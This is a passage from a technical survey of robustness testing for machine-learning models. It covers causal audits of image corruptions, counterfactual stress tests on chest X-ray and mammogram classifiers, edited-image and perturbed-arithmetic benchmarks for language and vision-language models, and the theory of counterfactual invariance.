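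The average effect was a loss of about 5 points of accuracy, so the typical error is less than a fifth of a typical effect. The largest error was 2.9 points. Gaussian noise in one graph lowered ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 12.9 points, and the audit's estimate was 10.0. Small effects are harder to measure. A change in brightness lowered the same network's accuracy by 0.6 points in another graph, where the estimate was 2.0. The audit can identify the most damaging factors in these domains, but it can't reliably rank factors whose effects differ by only a point or two.

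### When factors interact

The next table gives the true change in ResNet-50's accuracy, in percentage points, when the severity of a corruption rises from 0 to 1. The first column of figures is for the corruption on its own, as in ImageNet-C, and the others are for the first two random graphs.

| Corruption | Alone | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −7.0 | −12.4 |
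| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0 | −4.8 |
| Contrast | −14.1 | not in graph | −27.2 |

Impulse noise reduces accuracy much less when it is combined with other corruptions. One likely reason is that ResNet-50 has less accuracy left to lose. It classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, but only 39.8% of the images from the first graph and 33.4% of those from the second. Lower starting accuracy can't explain the result for contrast, which reduces accuracy almost twice as much in the second graph as it does alone. The figures for the graphs are also total effects. In the first graph, for example, impulse noise influences the severity of shot noise, so an intervention on impulse noise changes both.

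These differences affect which corruption a developer should address first. When corruptions are applied one at a time, impulse noise is the most damaging of the ten types for ResNet-50, and contrast is only sixth. But a developer who expects conditions like those in the second graph should work on contrast first.

Interactions also occur with real equipment. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) repeatedly X-rayed an artificial breast containing a lesion and recorded the suspicion score that a commercial system gave the lesion. They varied the tube's voltage and its loading, which is the current multiplied by the exposure time. With one combination of X-ray source and filter, each extra kilovolt raised the score by 3.0 points at the lowest loading and lowered it by 2.9 points at the highest. The average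 over the six loadings is only 0.2 points per kilovolt, so voltage would seem hardly to matter if only the average were reported.

Both extremes are far from clinical practice. Voltage had no clear effect at the loading closest to the machine's automatic setting. The experiment also used a single artificial lesion and measured a score instead of accuracy.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, found a similar dependence with an ordinary camera. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them with the room lights on and off, under many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. With automatic exposure, switching the lights changed the accuracy of four networks by 2.4 to 4.4 points. With manual settings held fixed, the change reached 18.2 points for the worst combination, in the network that had been least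 affected under automatic exposure. Because the experimenters set every factor themselves, the comparison needs no adjustment for confounding.

Interactions make it harder to divide a loss among its causes, because each cause's share can depend on the order in which we change them. Suppose that in the invented example a new camera always uses a low ISO, and 90% of its photographs are dim. Accuracy falls from 77.8% to 63.0%, a loss of 14.8 points. If we change the light first and then the ISO, the light accounts for 9.1 points and the ISO for 5.7. If we change the ISO first, it accounts for 2.8 points and the light for 12.0.

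*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) addresses this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here it would attribute 10.6 points to the light and 4.2 to the ISO. Like the audit, the method requires a causal graph.

### When the graph is wrong

Drenkow and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in the graph by adding or deleting random arrows and repeating the audit. Deleting up to four arrows increased the average error by 0.38 points for ResNet-50 and 0.44 for the other two networks. Adding up to four increased it by at most 0.04 points.

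Extra arrows in the causal graph should do little harm. If the graph includes every true arrow and has no cycles, the listed causes of a factor include all its real causes and none of its effects, so adjusting for them is valid even if some are unnecessary.

A missing arrow is more dangerous because the audit may fail to adjust for a confounder. In the invented example, someone who left out the arrow from light to ISO would report an effect of −12.4 points instead of +2. Drenkow and colleagues suggest their errors stayed small because a wrong arrow affects only part of the graph and because the random forest is robust to minor mistakes.

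Another likely reason is that the confounding in their domains was weak. Five factors form ten pairs, so a random graph has about five arrows on average, and deleting four removes most of them. If that barely changes the estimates, a naive comparison might have done almost as well. Some errors were also larger than the averages suggest. In one graph, deleting four arrows added 1.6 points to the error for ConvNeXt-B.

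Every incorrect graph in the tests contained all five factors, with their severities recorded exactly, and none had reversed arrows. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which describes a related adjustment during training, notes that medical imaging studies routinely record the scanner, site and protocol. It also warns that the adjustment only partly corrects for a confounder measured with noise and does not correct for an unmeasured one.

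The audit also remains untested on real camera data. Drenkow and colleagues used simulated distortions because public benchmarks rarely include camera settings, but some suitable collections exist. The photographs from Baek and colleagues' screen experiment come with full camera settings. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light, taken under six lighting conditions. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) uses another collection, FlickrExif, whose labels include the ISO.

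One could select photographs from the screen experiment so that a high ISO usually goes with a dark room, run the audit on the selection, and compare its estimate with the effect in the full set. This would test the adjustment on real images, but not whether people can draw the right graph for a camera they don't control. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that such graphs are hard to verify.

### A model that is insensitive and inaccurate

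Drenkow and colleagues also audited six models that divide a picture into separate objects. They used 3D software to render simple scenes while varying the lighting, exposure, aperture and rendering noise. They measured performance by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the objects.

One model, GENESISv2, had low sensitivity to every factor, but its average overlap was also low. Like the constant predictor in the two-feature example, it performed so poorly that its performance could not fall much. The audit was more useful for comparing SPACE and SPAIR, the two best models. Their average overlap was similar, but SPACE was less sensitive to most factors.

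A second audit examined three methods that estimate how each pixel moves between video frames, and found that each factor had nearly the same effect on all three. The effect of aperture on their error was 57.7, 58.0 and 58.0, and the effects of the other factors were just as close. Aperture had by far the largest effect on every method, and lighting had the smallest.

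## Stress tests with generated and edited inputs

A hospital that is about to replace its scanner has no labelled films from the new one, so it can't measure accuracy on them or audit the scanner's effect. It could instead convert its existing films into the versions the new scanner would have made of the same patients. ImageNet-C's software corrupts pixels with fixed formulas, but nobody has a formula for the difference between two scanners, so a generative model has to learn it from images.

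### Making a counterfactual image

In the toy X-ray model, we calculated how bright one film would have been at the other hospital by inferring its noise U, changing H and recomputing the brightness. A deep structural causal model does the same for a whole image, using neural networks instead of the equation. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to test medical classifiers.

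1. An encoder network infers latent variables z from a real image x and its recorded attributes a, such as the scanner. Like U, z should hold everything about the image that the attributes don't determine, including the patient's anatomy.
2. The experimenter changes one attribute, which turns a into a′.
3. A decoder network produces a new image from z and a′.

The two networks form a variational autoencoder. In its simplest version, training maximizes

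E[log p(x | z, a)] − β KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution over z and KL measures how far q departs from a reference distribution p(z). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second limits how much information z can carry. The decoder receives the scanner anyway, so storing it in z as well incurs a penalty without improving the reconstruction. If z carried the scanner nonetheless, the decoder could ignore a′ and return almost the same image.

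Stammel and colleagues assume a causal graph for chest X-rays in which scanner and recorded sex each have an arrow to the image but not to each other. The generator isn't given a diagnosis, so an edit can preserve signs of pneumonia only if the latent variable z encodes them. Good training images don't guarantee that these signs will be preserved.

Different models can fit the same images but imply different counterfactuals. Suppose the noise in the toy model is symmetric around zero, and replace the third equation with X := 2Y + 3H + (1 − 2H)U. This only flips the sign of the noise at hospital 1, so both models imply the same distribution of films under every intervention. But for a sick patient's film with a brightness of 5.4 at hospital 1, the original model gives a counterfactual brightness of 2.4 at hospital 0, and the new one gives 1.6.

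The other reason is confounding. About 6% of the reference films from one scanner showed pneumonia, compared with 2% from the other. In the toy model, films from hospital 1 are brighter by 3.66 on average, with 3 due to the hospital and 0.66 due to the higher prevalence of pneumonia. A generator that is given the hospital but not the diagnosis might subtract the whole 3.66. The sick patient's film would then have a brightness of 1.74 instead of 2.4 and look slightly healthier than it should.

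Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a correct graph and identifiable counterfactuals. They add that changing the recorded sex may also change anything else that differs between men's and women's films in the data. They therefore support the method with a comparison to real films.

### Chest X-rays and mammograms

For X-rays, they trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 films. They trained each classifier on one group only, such as films from Philips scanners or films of men. They then tested it on real films from the other group (IDC scanners or women) and on counterfactual versions of films from its own group. Three architectures, three random seeds and two directions gave 18 classifiers for each shift. They tested another 36 on a change of scanner and sex together.

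Stammel and colleagues measured average precision, which summarizes how well a classifier ranks films with pneumonia above the others. Average precision depends on the prevalence of pneumonia in the test set, so a difference in prevalence alone could be mistaken for a scanner effect. They therefore selected real films that matched the classifier's own test films in pneumonia status and age group, and gave the counterfactual set the same size and share of pneumonia cases.

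The mammogram experiments used the EMBED collection. Nine classifiers were trained to grade breast density on images from one type of scanner, then tested on images from three other types, which gave 27 comparisons. Performance was measured by AUC, and the matching was based on breast density.

They also tried five simple edits: changes to gamma, contrast, brightness and sharpness, and a blur. The table shows how closely each kind of test tracked the change in performance on real images.

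| Shift | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple edit | Kendall's τ, generated images | Kendall's τ, best simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | not stated |

The generated images did better than the simple edits on every shift, but the 0.93 for X-ray scanners comes mostly from predicting the direction of the change. Average precision fell on Philips films and rose on IDC films, and the generated images reproduced both changes. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, 81 of which combine a classifier tested on Philips films with one tested on IDC films. If the generated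 images ranked all 81 correctly and did no better than chance on the other 72, τ would be 81/153, or 0.53. The actual value is 0.49. The test therefore seems to have shown which change of scanner lowers precision, but not which classifier it would affect most.

τ is 0.53 for recorded sex and 0.77 for the combined shift, both higher than this kind of agreement could produce, so in these two cases the generated images helped to rank classifiers under the same shift.

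The size of the predicted change was less reliable. On Philips films, the predicted change in average precision was off by a mean of 0.017, compared with 0.041 for the best simple edit. On IDC films it was off by 0.032, about the same as blurring. For mammograms, the generated images gave the right direction in 96% of cases but underestimated some drops, especially on the Senograph 2000D scanner. The mean error there was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from a gamma change.

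The simple edits were also a somewhat weak baseline, because the classifiers had trained on images with altered colours and blur, and each edit had a single fixed strength. Stammel and colleagues present them as examples of common stress tests, not as the best available predictors. They report no significance tests, because results that share architectures and test films are not independent. Some of the real cohorts also had few pneumonia cases, the lowest count being 54.

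Stammel and colleagues trained one generator per dataset on images from every scanner in the experiment, including scanners used only to test the classifiers. The generator's training data included no diagnoses and no images from the test patients. The results therefore apply to a hospital that can obtain many unlabelled images from the new scanner but few labelled ones, a common situation for rare diseases. They don't show that a generator can generalize to a scanner absent from its training data.

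### Editing photographs for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words. To test these models, people usually instruct a general-purpose image editor to change an image rather than train a generator for one attribute. Nothing guarantees that the rest of the image will stay the same.

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to test whether models' answers match what a picture shows or what would be expected in it. In one pair of pictures, the original shows a roll of masking tape on a warehouse shelf, and the edited version shows a bagel in its place. The model must answer whether the tape and the bagel are visible in each picture, and a case counts as solved only if all four answers are right. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved between 0% and 10% of 100 such cases. They identified the new object in 52%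 to 88% of cases but answered that the old one was gone in only 0% to 33%.

Lan and colleagues switched reasoning off for most of the models and limited replies to a few words, so these scores are for quick answers. The scores are also low by design, because the test kept only the candidate questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the six models, had answered incorrectly.

Keeping only the edited images that a model gets wrong also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 edited images are faulty, and the filtering model errs on 20% of the valid images and 90% of the faulty ones. The filter then keeps 180 valid images and 90 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from a tenth to a third. Lan and colleagues therefore had people inspect every image that passed the filter and reject or repair the faulty ones.

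### Checking that only the target changed

Software can check an edit by locating the target object and finding which pixels changed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test that removes one object from a photograph. The test rejects an edit if more than 20% of all pixels changed or if fewer than half of the changed pixels lie on the object. These filters, together with a check that the photograph contained a removable object, kept 35.5% of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 41.1% of 6,000 from another.

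Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, edit a feature that the model cited when explaining its answer. They accept an edit if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside the object's outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it. These rules differ a lot in strictness. If an edit changes all of an object that covers 5% of a picture, the object-removal test allows changes to another 5% of the picture, while Ding and colleagues' rule allows almost 28.5%.

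Neither rule can detect a small change that matters, so both teams also used human judgments. In the object-removal study, a manual audit of 141 examples found 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions correct. Ding and colleagues' automatic check agreed with one annotator in 89.8% of 128 cases and with the other in 95.3%, while the annotators agreed with each other in 86.7%.

Even when an edit succeeds, the right answer can be unclear. Ding and colleagues describe a model that recognizes a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. After an editor removes the headlights, "car" is still correct, and the model makes a mistake only if it still cites the headlights. They use a language model to judge this, which adds a source of variation. When a different language model picked out the cited features and judged the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's consistency score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with one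 image editor and from 0.60 to 0.54 with another. Swapping the editors changed the score by only about 0.01.

### Edits that change nothing

Even a well-placed edit passes the whole picture through a generator, which may leave traces that affect the model. Researchers can measure this effect with a no-op edit, in which they instruct the same editor to reproduce the picture without changing its content. The object-removal study did this for 500 pictures and one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and counted how often the model's top answer changed.

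| When the model explains itself | No-op edit | Object removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After answering | 3.6% | 9.4% | 5.8 points |
| Before answering | 8.0% | 13.8% | 5.8 points |

Removing an object changed 5.8 points more answers than the no-op edits did, whether or not the model explained itself first. This suggests that explaining first does not make the model more sensitive to missing objects, although it would appear to without the no-op control. When the explanation came first, the no-op edits changed more than half as many answers as removing an object did. Subtracting the two rates assumes that the missing object and the editor's traces affect answers independently, which may be only roughly true.

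*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary pictures, such as a peacock with two legs, with edited ones, such as a peacock with three. Gemini generated or regenerated the ordinary pictures too, so both kinds carry traces of the same generator.

Equalizing the traces can still leave other differences between ordinary and edited pictures. In a task about which way an object faces, every edited object faced up or down and no ordinary one did. Qwen3-VL 32B scored 93.3% on the ordinary pictures and 45.9% on the edited ones, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the gap could reflect a general difficulty with these two directions.

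### What human filtering keeps

Wang and colleagues had two annotators answer the question for every picture without knowing the intended answer. They kept a picture only if both annotators gave the intended answer and found its quality acceptable. This left 510 of 936 edited pictures. They kept about 90% of the pictures in which the edit changed the shape of a traffic sign, but only 36% of those in which it changed the number of an animal's legs.

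Filtering this strict makes a wrong answer much more likely to reflect a failure of the model. It also limits the test to changes an editor can make cleanly, so accuracy on the pictures that pass may differ from accuracy on three-legged animals in general.

A wrong answer on a valid edit also doesn't prove that the model can't detect the change. Wang and colleagues found that adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy by 27.2 points on edited pictures, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The model could evidently do much of the counting and colour naming, but without examples it often gave the typical answer for the object.

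### Comparing generated images with real ones

No-op edits cannot show whether a result also holds for photographs, so Lan and colleagues repeated the section of their test on objects with an unusual number of parts, using 20 cases built from real photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 6 of 20 right (30%), compared with 26 of 100 (26%) for generated pictures. Lan and colleagues conclude that artefacts of image generation are not the main reason the test is hard.

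This control is weak, partly because it has only 20 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. The real photographs also went through the editor, so the comparison tests the effect of the scene's origin, not the effect of editing. The only model tested on the control cases was the one used to filter the questions. If the control cases passed through the same filter, the model's low accuracy on both sets is partly a result of that selection.

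A larger comparison found that generated pictures were easier. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They looked for errors caused by a misleading feature, such as an umbrella on a sunny day that leads the model to answer "rainy". GPT-4o proposed 1,717 such cases, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each accepted case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which accuracy differed between the two sets by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models.

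That last filter can pass features that have no effect. If a feature had no effect and a model was right half the time, a test with ten pictures of each kind would still show a drop of at least 30 points 13% of the time. With three models and independent errors, at least one model would show such a drop for about a third of these features. Since 64% of the cases passed, many of the effects must be real, but probably not all.

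OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0% on the 124 real images, 50.0% on generated pictures with the same misleading features, and 85.5% on ordinary questions. All 15 models in the study scored higher on the generated pictures than on the real ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the generated scenes being simpler. A model that passes a test on generated pictures may therefore fail on the photographs those pictures imitate. However, the real images were also harder because each was selected for having misled GPT-4o.

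### Changing the names and numbers in a problem

Text is easier to edit than pictures because the tester knows exactly which words changed. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made such tests well known. It made templates from 100 school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K collection and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Accuracy fell for every language model tested when only the numbers changed, and the paper suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

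Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original 25 models. They used a statistical model that accounts for some templates being harder than others, since 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. The change in accuracy was significant for only 8 of the 20 models, even before correcting for running 20 tests.

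Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, so the edit made the arithmetic harder as well as unfamiliar. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem about 12 boxes of 3 pens scores 1.6, and the same problem with 48 boxes of 17 pens scores 2.9. After they adjusted for this score, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Two of the others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, lost accuracy only with the original prompt format. For these two models, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

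Some templates also have more than one right answer. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) found a question about how much more likely one roll of a die is than another. The answer could be the ratio of the two probabilities or their difference, so they specified that it should be in percentage points. To find such faults, they generated 20 versions of every problem, had Claude Opus 4.8 solve them, and reviewed each template on which it made a mistake. They translated the English templates into 14 other languages and ran the same review on the translations.

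### Adding irrelevant clauses

In a 2024 test, adding one clause that was supposed to make no difference lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. Some models lost as much as 65 points.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never published, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that failed, in a problem about basketball scores, was a remark that officials had reclassified three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would change the total.

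Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024 when all 945 clauses were used. With only the 117 irrelevant clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This held even for GPT-4o, so better models are not the main reason for the difference. The 2024 result may largely reflect a reasonable assumption that information in a question is there for a purpose.

The two models that audited the clauses often disagreed. One kept 36% of them and the other kept 12%, but the drop was near zero with either set. The clauses that passed may be easy to dismiss, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

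A tester can avoid such judgements by building the problem around its solution. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues represented each problem as a graph of quantities and added distracting quantities at controlled points. They found that the distractions significantly affected both the reasoning steps that models chose and their arithmetic. Ambiguous clauses therefore don't explain every failure of this kind.

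### How current models do

Leading models now withstand most edits that do not change a problem's content, but many open-weight models do not. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, in 14 ways. Frontier models held up well, but open-weight reasoning models' accuracy fell by up to 55% on average. *GSM-Noise* (2026) reports the same divide for noisy versions of school problems.

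Smaller experiments gave similar results. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's causal judgements hardly changed across eight versions of the same tasks, while those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied more unless it reasoned step by step. *INDUCTION* (2026) describes a trial that replaced every symbol in 30 logic problems with nonsense words. The number of problems solved rose from 20 to 22 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 12 to 10 for Gemini 3. Such small changes in opposite directions are consistent with chance.

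In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard mistakes lowered GPT-5.4's score in reasoning mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop of any frontier system in the study. GSM8K was the most vulnerable task. If some of the mistakes changed digits, they changed the problem itself, and part of the drop would not be a failure of robustness.

Leading models are also still easily swayed by false information, a different kind of edit because it gives the model a reason to change its answer. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) adds a misleading statement to medical questions. The strongest type of statement misled GPT-5.4 in 39.6% of cases without reasoning and 36.1% with a medium amount. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning raised the success rate of these statements from 61.7% to 65.0%, and accuracy was 29.9% with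 them, compared with 83.5% on the original questions.

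## When passing a stress test predicts accuracy under a real shift

A model passes a stress test when it gives the same answer after an irrelevant edit, but whoever deploys it usually wants to know how accurate it will be in a new domain. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows when passing the test implies something about that accuracy.

Let Z be a factor that should not influence the prediction, such as a film's genre when a model predicts star ratings from reviews. Write X(z) for the text the same reviewer would have written if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1,

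f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

A stress test checks this equation on a few pairs of texts. For example, a tester might replace "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", who is known for romances, and see whether the predicted rating changes. A counterfactually invariant predictor would pass every such test because it uses only the part of the text that Z does not affect.

### Text as a cause and as an effect of the label

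Veitch and colleagues compare two causal structures. In the first, the text causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, and the model predicts their votes. Z is the review's sentiment, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. In the second, the label causes the text, because a viewer's star rating reflects an opinion that shapes the review. In this case, Z is the genre.

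Z can be associated with the label Y for causal reasons. An enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which makes the review more helpful. The association can also come from a confounder, for instance if people who buy books write more cheerful reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. It can also come from selection, since a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews may include only the best horror films but most romantic comedies. Veitch and colleagues call the association purely spurious if the part of the text that Z affects gives no further information about Y once we know Z and the rest of the text.

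Nobody can observe both X(z) and X(z′) for the same review. But if f is counterfactually invariant, it must satisfy an independence condition that we can check in ordinary data that include Z:

- If the label causes the text, f(X) is independent of Z given Y. Among five-star reviews, for example, the predictions have the same distribution for every genre.
- If the text causes the label and there is confounding but no selection, f(X) is independent of Z.
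- If the text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious, f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

Veitch and colleagues turn these conditions into training penalties. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z, and the conditional penalty does the same separately for each label.

As with Kaur and colleagues' coloured digits, the wrong penalty can do harm. Suppose half of all films are comedies, and 30% of comedies and 70% of other films get positive reviews. A predictor that is right 90% of the time for each rating in each genre satisfies the conditional requirement. But it predicts "positive" for 34% of comedies and 66% of other films, and the marginal penalty punishes this gap even though it reflects real differences in ratings. The predictor can close the gap by using genre to raise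 its predictions for comedies, which makes it more sensitive to genre.

### Why independence is not enough

A predictor can satisfy the independence condition and still fail every stress test. Suppose half of all review sites print comedy reviews in blue and other reviews in red, while the other half do the opposite. If the type of site is unrelated to genre and rating, a review is equally likely to be blue or red whatever its genre, so a predictor that uses only the colour is independent of genre. But switching any review between comedy and another genre changes its colour and flips the prediction.

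*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that this problem is general. No set of independence conditions limits how often a non-constant yes-or-no prediction changes when Z changes. The paper also proves that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. So if Z affects every input, the only invariant predictors are generally constants.

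Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call the independence condition the closest substitute available from observational data. Anyone who trains a model with one of their penalties therefore still needs to test it on edited inputs.

### From invariance to accuracy

The theorem that connects invariance to accuracy covers new domains that are "causally compatible" with the training domain. Both domains must have the same causal graph and the same distribution of labels, P(Y). Only the non-causal association between Y and Z may differ, through a change in the confounder's distribution or in the selection rule. Under the conditions below, the best invariant predictor in the training domain, by squared error or cross-entropy, is also the best invariant predictor in the new one.

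If the label causes the text, the theorem needs no further conditions. If the text causes the label, the association must be purely spurious, and the domains may involve selection or confounding but not both. With confounding, the effects of the confounder and the text on the label must also be additive. If they interact, the relation between text and label can differ between domains, and no method can learn the new relation from the old data.

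When the label causes the text, an invariant predictor is equally accurate in both domains, because P(Y) is the same in both and the predictor uses only the parts of the text whose distribution given Y is also the same. In the film example, suppose that in a new domain 80% of comedies and 20% of other films get positive reviews. The invariant predictor is still right 90% of the time, but a rule that calls every comedy review negative and every other review positive falls from 70% accuracy to 20%.

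The condition on P(Y) matters even for a predictor that ignores genre, because its accuracy can change when only the share of positive reviews changes, just as a pneumonia detector's accuracy can change with prevalence.

### When a model that fails the test is more accurate

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. Veitch and colleagues show that a non-invariant predictor can have a lower worst-case error, with an example where the input is 1 exactly when Y and Z are both 1.

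Suppose the word "hilarious" appears in a review exactly when the review is positive and the film is a comedy, and a model sees only whether the word is there. Changing the genre of a positive review adds or removes the word, so any predictor that uses it fails the stress test. The best invariant predictor ignores the word and, if the labels are balanced, always gives a probability of one half, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that gives 1 when the word appears and one half otherwise can never have an error above 0.25, and its error is 0.21 when 30% of comedies get positive reviews and 0.15 when 80% do.

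The best invariant predictor is also the best worst-case predictor if the theorem's conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and no value of Z determines the label. A failed stress test is therefore a warning about accuracy mainly when the tester has reason to think the edited feature has only a non-causal link to the label.

### Experiments on reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is tiny by current standards. They first used Amazon clothing reviews, labeled by high or low star rating. They added one of two meaningless suffixes to every "and" and "the", and chose the reviews so that the suffix matched the label only 30% of the time. To test a trained model, they swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed.

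The label causes the text here, so the conditional penalty is the right one. It reduced label flips to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy in the training domain. The lowest flip rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and penalties strong enough to make the model insensitive also lowered its accuracy.

The next experiments used sentiment as Z and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. One task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful. The other was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which is a cause of the text. The matching penalty reduced sensitivity to the swaps in both tasks. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty.

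To measure accuracy under a shift, the researchers varied how often sentiment and label matched in the test data. Ordinary models lost accuracy quickly as the match rate rose from its training value of 30%, and in the helpfulness task they did worse than chance at 80%. Models with the matching penalty were more accurate on the shifted data and somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. These results support the theorem, but the researchers created the shifts and kept the labels balanced, so the new domains satisfied the theorem's conditions by design. The experiments don't show how often real domains satisfy those conditions.

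They also tested an association they had not created, using MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. People wrote each second sentence to fit a given label, so the label causes the text, and they often used words like "not" for contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not help.

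### When nobody has recorded the factor

All these penalties require data on Z. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) studies the more common case in which we know only which domain each example came from. It describes how a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs performed unevenly across 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs, and nobody knew in advance which of these factors would matter.

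They assume that Z affects the input but not the label, and that an unrecorded common cause links Z to the label more strongly in some domains than in others. They prove that every shift of this kind has one of three causal structures. Under each structure, invariant features φ(X) must meet a different requirement.

| Structure | Example | Requirement | Does the best predictor on invariant features carry over? |
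|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Eye disease from a photograph | φ(X) independent of E given Y | Nearly, if P(Y) changes little |
| The common cause affects the label directly | Helpfulness of a review | φ(X) independent of E | No guarantee without more assumptions |
| The invariant features are the label's causes | Disease from many medical tests | Y independent of E given φ(X) | Yes |

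Behnam and Wang's method tries to use the data to choose among these same three requirements. Wang and Veitch argue that the choice requires knowing the causal structure, and that the wrong requirement can increase reliance on Z.

IRM suits the last row of the table. Wang and Veitch tested it on a case outside that row, using generated data with two binary features. X₁ differs from the label 25% of the time in every domain. X₂ differs from it 5% to 20% of the time in the four training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. The label causes both features, and its distribution varies between training domains. IRM learned to predict the positive class only when both features were positive, and was 42.5% accurate in the test domain. After Wang and Veitch reweighted the examples so that every domain had the same label distribution, IRM used only X₁ and reached the best possible accuracy,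 75%.

When X₁ causes the label instead, the same reweighting destroys the stable relation between them. Before reweighting, X₁ agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Afterwards, it agrees about 61% of the time in two training domains and 72% in the other two. IRM then learned to ignore both features. Balancing the labels is a routine training step, and few people would think of it as a causal assumption.

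If we had a set of edits that covered every possible change in Z and nothing else, we would not need to know the structure. Wang and Veitch prove that training a network to give the same output before and after every such edit yields the best invariant predictor in all three cases. Real sets of edits are incomplete, and some edits change the correct answer. For example, recolouring a bird in a photograph can make it look like another species.

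Knowing the structure is still not enough if some causes of the label are missing from the data. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) both point out that the best predictor can then change between domains even though the label's mechanism stays the same, as in the earlier example with a hidden common cause.

### Invariance in data and invariance under intervention

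Features can have the same distribution in every training domain without being useful. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, give the example of traces left by an image-processing step that all the domains share. They argue that the usual requirement, that features have the same distribution in every domain given the label, does not determine what would happen if someone changed a feature.

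"Changing one feature" is ambiguous inside a network, because another network could compute sums and differences of the same features instead and make exactly the same predictions. Interventions on features are therefore comparable between domains only if each feature means the same thing in every domain.

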